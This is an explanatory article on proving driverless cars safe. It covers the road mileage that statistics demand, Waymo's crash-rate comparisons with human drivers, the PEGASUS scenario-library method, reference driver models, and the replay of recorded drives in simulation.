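# Simulation, scenario libraries and accelerated testing as substitutes for road mileage in proving driverless cars safe

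## Why can road testing alone not prove that a driverless car is safe?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving of a car within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer intends it to drive in. A robotaxi's domain might cover the surface streets of one metropolitan area, day and night, in rain but not in snow. SAE International, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, calls such a vehicle Level 4. Level 2 systems, which are already available to car buyers, need a human driver who stays alert. Level 5, driving under all conditions with no human input, does not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

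Developers test driverless cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. In simulation, the driving software runs against a computer model of the road and its traffic. A simulated crash does no damage and engineers can repeat it exactly, but the result is only as accurate as the model. On a closed track, a real car with real tyres and sensors faces staged events, such as a dummy pedestrian moving on a rail, but each event takes hours to set up. On public roads everything is real, but testers control almost none of the conditions and have to wait for dangerous situations to arise.

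Road testing alone is a difficult way to prove that a driverless car is safe, because the car must be driven a very long way before its crash record can be usefully compared with that of human drivers. The appeal of testing on public roads is that both the car and the traffic are real.

### Miles without a death

According to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death about every 92 million miles, even with drunk and distracted drivers included.

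Take the easiest case for the developer, a fleet that never kills anyone. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and let R = 1 − F be the reliability, the chance of getting through that mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk and the miles are independent, the chance of n clean miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Now suppose the fleet has driven n clean miles and a sceptic suggests that its true reliability is only R, no better than the benchmark. The sceptic has to believe that a run of luck with probability Rⁿ took place. The tester picks a confidence level C and keeps driving until that probability has fallen to 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

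n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95 percent confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0. With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, the denominator, ln(R), is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 275 million miles.

For rates this small, ln(R) is almost equal to −F, so the required distance is three divided by the failure rate. The fleet must therefore drive three times the average distance between human-caused deaths without a death. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the same rule appears in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when no component has failed.

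The required mileage depends on the confidence level and the human death rate used for comparison. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent confidence for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2022 at 1.34 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement at 95 percent confidence to about 224 million miles. Either change still leaves a requirement of tens or hundreds of millions of miles.

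Kalra and Paddock converted miles into time by imagining a fleet of 100 cars driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to complete the clean run. It was larger than any fleet they knew of. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

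Even a car much safer than human drivers can fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A system half as deadly as human drivers would pass only about 22 percent of the time, and one ten times safer than human drivers would still fail about one time in four. A tester who decides in advance to allow one death needs about 435 million miles. The tester may not respond to a failure by extending the test until the average looks better. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that doing so raises the chance of a false pass above the stated level. If the failure was severe enough, the developer has to modify the system and begin a new test from zero.

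### Two harder questions

Real systems will have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to measure a death rate rather than bound it. When events are rare and independent, a count of x events has a standard deviation of about √x. The 95 percent confidence interval is then x plus or minus 1.96√x, and half its width divided by the estimate is 1.96/√x. For an estimate good to plus or minus 20 percent, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the imaginary fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years. A safer car would need more miles because the required number of deaths stays the same.

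Their last question is the one that matters most for policy: is the system better than people? Suppose its true death rate is 20 percent below the human one, 0.872 per 100 million miles against 1.09. Writing H for the human rate and λ for the system's, the miles required are

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring a car safer than people when it isn't to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of recognising a car that really is safer. The required distance is 11.3 billion miles, which would take 518 years. Dropping the power requirement reduces it to 5 billion miles, but then a car that really is 20 percent safer passes only half the time. Small improvements are impractical to detect because the gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator. For a car 5 percent safer than people, the distance is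 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, and the mileage shrinks in proportion. These are Kalra and Paddock's results, with the time their 100-car fleet would need:

| What the fleet must show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
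| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20 percent better than human, 80 percent power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Crash rates can predict death rates only if a driverless car's crashes are fatal as often as a human driver's, and nothing guarantees that they are. A car that never speeds but sometimes misreads a scene could have many harmless collisions and few deaths, or the reverse.

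Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic, because they had calculated them as if the human death rate were known and constant. The rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it has since risen again. Treating it as uncertain increases the number of test miles required.

### What driverless fleets have measured since

Google's project became Waymo, now the largest American operator of driverless taxis. Its public safety dashboard lists 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. In late October the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). Waymo's analysis three months before the June one had covered a little over 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet adds about 50 million a quarter, nine times the pace of RAND's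 imaginary fleet. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes 16 months, but the 8.8 billion needed to measure a death rate at the human level would take 44 years.

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage data from the same counties, keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and weights the result towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that never reach the police. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so the national human rate is 1.9 per million miles when counting crashes and 3.3 when counting vehicles. A fleet that reports each of its own cars' collisions should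 be compared with the vehicle rate, but RAND's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles was a crash rate.

Waymo's comparison through June 2026 comes out as follows. The crash counts in the last column follow from its published differences.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes: Waymo against expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 against 1,024 |
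| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 against 58 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95 percent interval extends to just about nine, while human drivers would have had 58. RAND's multi-year figures for injuries assumed a car 20 percent better than human drivers, and it takes much less time to show that a car is 80 percent better.

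Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it reports them only within its "serious injury or worse" category. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of one death could easily be due to chance. The results for some rarer crash types are also inconclusive. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 that the benchmark predicts, but the difference is not statistically significant.

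IIHS has provided an outside check on Waymo's own safety figures. It reviewed the 736 public-road crashes that all operators reported from 2021 to 2024 with the automation engaged, and judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of the study. The cars did not use freeways, where people have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes, and they often drive empty, which leaves fewer people aboard to hurt. Using California's data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles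 carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or out, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Its rate of airbag crashes is as far below the human rate as its rate of injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

The discussion so far concerns one company. Operators must report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can compute a crash rate for those that keep their mileage private. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of this kind are limited to operators that publish their mileage. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis passed 10 million miles in December 2026, a total that may include supervised driving. Ten million miles could reveal a large difference in injuries but are far too few to compare deaths.

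### Whose miles, and where?

The failure-free formula uses a single value of R for all n miles, so it assumes that the system and the mix of driving conditions stay the same, although both change in a working fleet.

Driverless-car software changes constantly, and in the strict statistical sense each new release starts with no miles. An update that makes a car brake earlier for cyclists, for example, may also make it brake for shadows, a fault that the previous release's miles would not reveal. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because, it says, dividing them would reduce statistical power.

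In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. Suppose a new release went to the whole fleet for a month and doubled the risk of every kind of crash. At Waymo's average rates, injury crashes would rise from about 12 to about 23, and the engineers would notice. The expected number of serious crashes would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4. There would be a two-in-three chance that the month passed without one, so serious crashes alone would probably not reveal the added risk.

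There is still some case for pooling miles across releases, because a new release shares most of its code and training with the last one. The record has also been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80 percent below the human rate, and the figure is now 82 percent, many releases later. That is decent evidence about how Waymo makes changes, and it supports confidence in the next release to the extent that the next change resembles the earlier ones. A new generation of hardware on a new car is a bigger change than a software patch, and by July 2026 Waymo had begun driving its sixth-generation system on the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

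Crash rates differ between cities as well as between versions, so results from one city can be a poor guide to another. Waymo's dashboard puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. The fleet's advantage over human drivers also varies by city, and Waymo and IIHS rank the cities differently. For injury crashes, Waymo finds its largest reduction in San Francisco (90 percent) and its smallest in Los Angeles (65 percent). IIHS, counting all police-reportable crashes over an earlier period, found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco against 76 percent in Phoenix, and a rate 4 percent above the human one in Austin, where the sample was small.

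A more serious problem is conditions that the old city lacks altogether. None of the five areas in Waymo's comparison gets appreciable snow. A hundred million failure-free miles in Phoenix would include almost no icy ones, so the total would look the same whether the system handled ice well or badly. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and Denver gets snow and ice in winter. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* counts failure-free distance as evidence only if the test sufficiently covers the hazardous situations that matter, known and unknown, and it requires the tester to argue separately that the chosen routes achieve this. Teoh and colleagues' *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, likewise restricts its results to the driverless vehicles it studied.

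Road mileage is therefore now a good way to measure how a fleet has compared with human drivers over particular years and in particular cities. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock doubted that this comparison could be made for injuries without an impractical amount of driving, unless the cars were substantially better than human drivers, as Waymo's were. But a developer deciding whether to release a new version, or to open in a new city, has few or no miles with that version or in that city. Waymo uses its dashboard to check past performance, but decides on each release beforehand, against separate acceptance criteria.

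Evidence for that earlier decision has to come from something other than accumulated driving. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo concedes that nobody can find every rare case on the road and says it uses simulation to encounter some of them first. Kalra and Paddock had already listed the alternatives: virtual testing, tests built on scenarios (short stretches of traffic that an engineer specifies in advance), and accelerated testing. Accelerated testing today includes importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur and then adjusts the results to reflect their real frequency. Kalra and Paddock added that even with all these methods it might not be possible to establish a car's safety before the public uses it, and recalls of driverless software since then lend some support to that warning.

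## How does a scenario library work, and what did the PEGASUS project build?

A scenario library is an organised collection of traffic situations from which engineers draw tests. It assumes that most miles are uneventful. If a car follows another along a dry motorway for an hour and nobody brakes or changes lane, engineers learn very little about its safety from those sixty or seventy miles. If they can write down the situations in which crashes happen, they can test those and skip the rest.

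The German research project PEGASUS developed this idea in detail for motorways between January 2016 and June 2019. Its 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the testing company TÜV SÜD. Germany's economics ministry paid €16.3 million of the €34.5 million budget, according to *Project for the establishment of generally accepted quality criteria, tools and methods*, a summary from the country's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt).

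The partners chose a "highway chauffeur" as the example system to test. It drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, handles stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. This is Level 3 automation, which means the person in the driver's seat may do something else but has to take over when prompted.

Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function* reduced the project to two questions: how safe is safe enough, and how can a developer verify that a system reaches that level consistently? The project took its answer to the first largely from a German ethics commission, which in 2017 had called automated driving reasonable if it promised to do less damage than human drivers. The second was harder because of the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock had described. Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that testers would have to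 drive 6.14 billion kilometres on German motorways to show with 95 percent confidence that a system halves the human risk of a fatal accident.

### From recordings to test cases

The project built a database as an alternative to driving those kilometres. Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues describe how the database turns raw recordings into tests in *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*. The material comes from accident records, test drives, long-term studies of ordinary drivers, driving simulators and experts' knowledge. Most of it involves no automation, because an automated car will have to deal with the same traffic as everyone else. Simulator studies add problems that automation creates, such as a driver losing track of whether he or the car is in charge.

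These sources differ greatly. An accident file covers a few seconds, sometimes in little detail, while a study of ordinary drivers produces huge amounts of sensor data in which hardly anything happens. Each owner therefore converts the data to common signal names, units, structure and coordinates before uploading it. Shared software then calculates quantities the sensors did not record, such as time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed its speed. It also estimates how likely it is that each moment of the recording shows a known type of event, such as a cut-in, and extracts the stretches that match.

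Many clips of cut-ins together show how the gaps and speeds vary, and the database stores that variation as a set of distributions. Engineers then select combinations to test, using estimates of how often a situation arises, how badly it could end and how well a human driver could control it.

A recording also must be reworked before it can serve as a test. Sensors on a car measure the distances to other vehicles, and those distances reflect the recording driver's own reactions. If he braked hard when another car cut in, the recorded gap never closed. Replaying that gap to a system that brakes too late would hide its mistake. The engineers therefore convert the distances into paths along the road, which the other vehicles follow while the system under test controls its own car.

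Contributors also have to describe a scene in the same way, so PEGASUS used a six-layer model. The model grew out of a four-layer scheme in a doctoral thesis, and successive publications moved items between layers and renamed them. In *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) settled the definitions and extended them to cities. The table uses their layer names, with a motorway cut-in as an example.

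| Layer | What it holds | In a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights | Three lanes, each 3.5 metres wide |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps | A guardrail beside the left lane |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, temporary or covered markings | None |
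| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians and animals, whether moving or not | Two cars, with their speeds and the gap between them |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy road | Daylight, dry road |
| 6. Digital information | State of lights and switchable signs, radio messages, network coverage | The limit shown on an electronic sign |

Some of the boundaries between layers are unintuitive at first. A traffic light belongs to layer 1 but its current colour belongs to layer 6, and a tree moves from layer 4 to layer 3 once it has finished falling across the road. Separate layers let an engineer change the weather without changing anything else, or leave out the buildings when testing only the path-planning software. The model describes what is physically present and doesn't specify how anyone should respond to it.

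### One cut-in, ten million tests

PEGASUS described scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words: on a three-lane motorway, a slower car in the right-hand lane moves into the middle lane just ahead of the automated car. Experts can discuss this and agree that it belongs in the library, but a computer cannot run it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, ideally with a distribution from the database. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and that is something a simulator or a test track can reproduce. With illustrative numbers, the cut-in might look like this:

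| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80 to 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60 to 120 km/h | 70 km/h |
| Gap when it starts to move over | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Its sideways speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Its braking after the lane change | 0 to 6 m/s² | 0 |
| Lane width | 3 to 3.75 m | 3.5 m |
| Rainfall | 0 to 10 mm per hour | 0 |

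Trying ten values of each of the seven parameters takes 10 million concrete tests. If each simulation takes one computer a minute, the set takes 19 years of computing. That is manageable on a large cluster, but every further parameter multiplies the work by ten. Form's own example, a car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a rainy bend, has ten parameters, including the size of the raindrops. At ten values each, it needs 10 billion tests and 19,000 years of computing, and it is only one logical scenario. The grid is not especially fine either, since ten values between 80 and 130 km/h are more than 5 km/h apart.

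PEGASUS therefore searched the grid instead of testing every point in it. Its simulation software varied the parameters automatically to find collisions and other safety violations, then searched for the border of the region where they occurred. If every gap above 25 metres is safe at a given speed and every gap below 15 metres is unsafe, the informative tests are the ones in between. This search works best when a system's behaviour changes smoothly. It can miss isolated failures, such as a perception system failing to detect a silver trailer at one particular sun angle.

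The project sent all its logical scenarios to simulation and used the test track to test the complete car in selected concrete ones. For a cut-in on the track, a remotely coordinated car or a soft, crashable dummy vehicle moved into the test car's lane. On public roads, the testers could choose the route, weather and time of day but not the events, so road driving had no direct link to the list of test cases. They used it mainly to find unexpected situations, which they added to the database. The engineers could also compare their simulations with the road and track drives, which mattered because, according to a project poster by Groh, Wagner and colleagues, nobody could validate the simulation as a whole.

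The results then went into a safety argument. This structured document starts from the conditions under which the public would accept such a car, derives safety goals from them, and attaches methods and test results to each goal. A result counted as evidence only if someone could trace it to a goal.

### What counts as a pass?

PEGASUS applied criteria in four stages at every moment of a test and combined the results. Passing every test that ends without a collision would be a poor rule, because some cut-ins are too sudden for any vehicle to avoid a crash, and a car can also drive badly and avoid one by luck. In Steininger's illustration, a test case fails the first two stages, passes the last two and counts as a pass overall.

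Regulators and developers have since relied more on reference driver models, which simulate an attentive human in the same scenario as the system and use the result as the standard. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, includes a simple model for cut-ins. The simulated driver becomes alert when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to its maximum of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

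In the concrete cut-in above, the automated car approaches the other at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. The model driver loses 9.6 metres of the gap before he brakes and about 7 more before the two speeds match, so he needs 16.5 metres. If the gap is 20 metres when he becomes alert, he avoids the crash, and a system that crashes has done worse than a careful human. If the gap is 15 metres, he crashes too, and the system's collision counts as unavoidable. Anyone can check the calculation, but the rule is narrow. It assumes a driver who can only brake, and it applies to motorway cut-ins, so it doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a van.

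*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo runs before it removes the human driver from its cars in a new area. The tests cover conflicts that other road users start. Waymo's standard for city streets is a simulated reference driver called NIEON, which is never impaired and always watches the conflict, unlike any real driver. Its response time is based on recordings of people, who react faster when a surprising event unfolds quickly. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening that time, and sets it stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, which no human driver can do.

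Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user, and in each group its system must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if a model puts the chance of serious injury at 5 percent or more. For child pedestrians the threshold is 1.5 percent. Because each group is judged separately, good results with trucks can't offset bad ones with cyclists. But the system can still hit someone whom NIEON would have missed, if it does well enough in other scenarios in the same group. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the test does not measure the expected crash rate.

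Waymo chooses scenarios to suit the comparison with NIEON. A case that the NIEON driver handles easily, or could never survive, adds little if the system gets the same result, so Waymo concentrates on cases that separate quick drivers from slow ones. This assumes that what is easy for an attentive human is easy for the machine. A car that brakes for a shadow on an empty road fails in a situation that no list of near misses would include. Kusano and colleagues leave such failures to other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated drives based on ordinary recordings.

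For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo began with its library from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and looked for missing scenarios. Its cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers added a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd, scooter riders who swerve out of a crosswalk and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. The finished set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and the system met the criteria.

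Waymo also checked the library against its own road tests. It reviewed 419 occasions on which a test driver had taken over and a simulation then ended in a collision initiated by another road user. The library had no counterpart for 106 of them, or 25 percent, even though Waymo was an experienced developer and had built it from crash records, its own driving data and a systematic list of manoeuvres. Many of the missing cases were ordinary, and 46 of them, or 43 percent, involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that nobody had thought to include. Waymo added the missing cases to the library.

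In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes around Chandler. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond with either the NIEON model or Waymo's system. In 16 conflicts, NIEON prevented 10 crashes and removed 84 percent of the serious-injury risk, while Waymo's system prevented 12 and removed 93 percent. Sixteen cases are too few to draw much from the two-crash difference, but they show that NIEON is a demanding standard, since it prevented most of a set of crashes that had killed people.

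### A more human reference driver

NIEON mainly determines when a human would react. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which also models how a driver interprets the situation and chooses what to do. ReD can represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids it. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

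*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that people act to minimise surprise. The simulated driver sees only how large another vehicle looks and how fast it is growing in his view, rather than its exact position and speed, so he can miss a slow approach at long range. He imagines many paths that the other vehicle might take, and favours those that obey the rules of the road until the vehicle starts to break them. He keeps to his plan as long as events match his expectations. When they don't, surprise accumulates, and once it passes a threshold he makes a new plan. In one run, a car ahead braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to decide that his plan no longer worked and 0.2 to move his foot, for a total of 1.4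 seconds.

The researchers compared the model with volunteers in a driving simulator in Leeds, where an oncoming car suddenly crossed into the driver's lane. When the car cut across steeply, most people avoided it by passing behind it, and so did the model. When it headed straight for them at a medium angle, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 percent of its runs. But when the car came only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. The researchers had tuned the model by hand to this experiment and to data on braking behind another car, so the agreement there is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. They kept the same settings for a further test at a junction. However, they programmed the traffic rules separately for each scenario, and a version for all city driving would need general rules.

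A realistic model of a human driver may not be the right benchmark. If the reference driver crashes four times out of five, a system that crashes half the time looks good. That standard is fair for testing whether the system drives better than people, but lenient for testing whether a crash was avoidable. The result also depends on the model's settings. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the same scenario fell from 82 to 52 percent. Waymo presents ReD as a careful and competent driver, so someone has to decide how much planning such a driver can do in a second. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can now test how much that choice matters.

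### From the motorway to the city

PEGASUS produced a method for assessing Level 3 motorway systems and a working example of the software chain. Its distinction between functional, logical and concrete scenarios spread further than the example system, and both the standard ISO 34502 and Waymo use it. ASAM (2021), which maintains the industry's simulation formats, credits the project with promoting a common understanding of two of them, OpenDRIVE for roads and OpenSCENARIO for what happens on them. Simulators from different suppliers are hard to compare without such formats.

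The project did not deliver a proof of safety. Steininger concluded that nobody could provide valid statistical proof before a system went on sale, and that manufacturers would have to keep monitoring it in the field. Bosch's final report in *PEGASUS*, by Speh, Brade and colleagues, groups the weaknesses of the approach as assumption coverage, unfounded evidence and unused evidence. Assumption coverage concerns whether the assumptions behind a test hold in reality. For example, if the cut-in table starts at a gap of 5 metres and people sometimes cut in at 3, no number of tests within the table will show what happens at that distance.

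PEGASUS also did not cover city traffic, which two successor projects took on. Galbas, in an overview of the project family, lists SET Level, with 20 partners from March 2019 to August 2022, and VVM, with 23 partners from July 2019 to June 2023. Both dealt with Level 4 and 5 systems. SET Level built the simulation platform and its tools, while VVM worked on the methods and the safety argument. Mosebach (2022) shows a scenario engine that assembles tests from building blocks such as intersections and roundabouts.

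Vehicles can collide in only a limited number of ways on a motorway, so PEGASUS could list its basic scenarios by where the other vehicle started and which part of the car it would hit. Such a list becomes unmanageable at an urban junction with cyclists, parked vans and pedestrians, so VVM started from the causes of danger. In the loop described by Galbas (2020), researchers use expert knowledge or data to identify a phenomenon that seems to make traffic critical, such as a blocked view. They propose how it causes danger, test the explanation with simulations and recordings, and move on to the next phenomenon. They stop when they can explain every relevant phenomenon in the data. A single well-understood cause can then represent thousands of street layouts. The method assumes that the number of causes is manageable and that each one eventually leaves traces in the data, which may take a long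 time for a very rare cause.

Other groups were building libraries at the same time. *Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (2020) combined ideas from PEGASUS, the French MOOVE project and the Dutch StreetWise database in a method for Level 3 to 5 systems. Safety Pool, an initiative of the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, set out to let organisations exchange scenarios across borders. Large developers have their own libraries, tailored to their cars and cities. Waymo's newest development, as of 2026, is ReD, which scores the tests without hand-written rules or human annotation. The company therefore thinks it could apply ReD automatically to sets of thousands of scenarios.

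## What can be learned by replaying recorded drives with new software?

In resimulation, engineers build a simulation from a recorded drive and run new software in it to find out what that software would have done on the same street at the same moment. A scenario library reduces a recorded event, such as another car cutting in, to a few numbers, but resimulation keeps details that nobody would have thought to specify. Engineers can also run every new release through the same drives.

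### From a recording to a test drive

The car records what its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) pick up, along with its own position and speed. Software turns these data into tracks, which give the position, heading and speed of each road user several times a second. Engineers place the tracks on a detailed map and choose a moment when the new software takes over, starting from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration.

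From then on the simulation advances in small time steps. The software receives what its sensors would pick up and chooses a path, and a model of the vehicle's physics moves the car along it. Another program scores the drive. It records a crash if the car overlaps with anything else, and it also checks for near misses and broken traffic rules. Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic for part of this scoring, including rating how comfortable the braking is.

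In open-loop replay, the software computes what it would do, but the car keeps following its recorded path. This can show whether a new release detects a pedestrian sooner than the old one. It is a poor test of driving because mistakes never build up. Even if the software's steering would have made the car drift out of its lane, the car is back on the recorded path at every step. In closed-loop simulation, the software's choices move the car and change what it meets next.

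Many tests fall between the two. The test car moves freely while everyone else follows the recording. This is called log replay or, in *DriveMLP* (2026), non-reactive simulation. Waymo calls it open-loop and compares it to stepping into a video, but *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its closed-loop tests.

### Two seconds of early braking

Suppose a car was driving at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The front car braked for a red light at 3 m/s², and the driver behind did the same one second later. They stopped 5 metres apart.

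New software now drives the front car and starts braking two seconds earlier, just as gently, which may well be an improvement. But the car behind is a recording, so it still begins to brake when it did on the day, which is now three seconds after the test car instead of one. By then the gap has shrunk from 20 metres to 6.5, and the test car is moving 9 metres per second (20 mph) slower than the recorded car, which hits it from behind at that relative speed 0.7 seconds later.

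Log replay can also hide mistakes. A recorded driver who gave way to the original car will give way again, even if the new software hesitates so long that a real driver would have gone first.

Li and colleagues ran four published driving models through 55 recorded scenes, once with log replay, in which other traffic can't react to the test car, and once with traffic that reacts. In 656 pairs of runs, crashes that were not the test car's fault fell from 195 with log replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the test car. Crashes that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be chance. The ranking of the four models stayed the same.

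The simplest reactive vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. A car-following formula then sets its braking, and once the way is clear it returns to its recorded timetable. In the example above, the driver behind would again brake a second after the test car and stop 5 metres behind it. Pedestrians need a different rule. Li and colleagues set the probability that someone at the kerb steps out within a short time Δt at

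1 − exp(−λΔt)

where λ depends on the gap in traffic, the time already spent waiting, whether there is a marked crossing and a few other things. They fitted the weights to recorded crossings, with one exception. Cars giving way were so rare in the data that the researchers had to assume most of that effect.

Developers also train neural networks to simulate all the traffic around the test car. Waymo's *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) generates the road users, their behaviour and the traffic lights for an entire simulated trip across a city, adding and removing vehicles as the test car drives.

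The results of a reactive simulation depend on the traffic model as well as on the system under test. For this reason *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but log replay for testing, which at least gives every system the same conditions. That is reasonable for ranking systems but much less so for judging safety, since 63 percent of the crashes under log replay in Li and colleagues' runs were not the test car's fault. Still, the concern about traffic models is justified. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with a few simple car-following vehicles, about half the runs changed from crash to no crash or the reverse, partly because there were fewer vehicles on the road. They have not tested whether their own traffic behaves like real drivers.

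Traffic models are usually judged by how closely they match the recording, which is a weak test of how they react. In the best-known benchmark, the simulator controls both the test car and the surrounding traffic, so it can steer them clear of each other. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removes the test car from the simulator's control. In its 2,636 eight-second scenes, the test car turns a different way from the recorded car, shifts sideways or changes speed, to test how the other vehicles respond. Plain log replay produced a collision in 83 percent of the scenes. The researchers chose departures that would cause conflict, so that figure does not show how often log replay fails in general.

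### New releases and takeovers

Developers use resimulation to check that a fix for one problem has not caused another. They run the old and new releases through the same cases and examine those where the results differ. In an example from Kusano and colleagues, a new Waymo release slowed down where the previous one would have passed, and it had more simulated collisions in total. Compared with Waymo's reference driver model, the increase was one collision. However, the reference driver starts from the situation the software has already put the car in. The comparison therefore measures only how well the software escapes from a conflict, and a release that got into more conflicts would not score worse for doing so.

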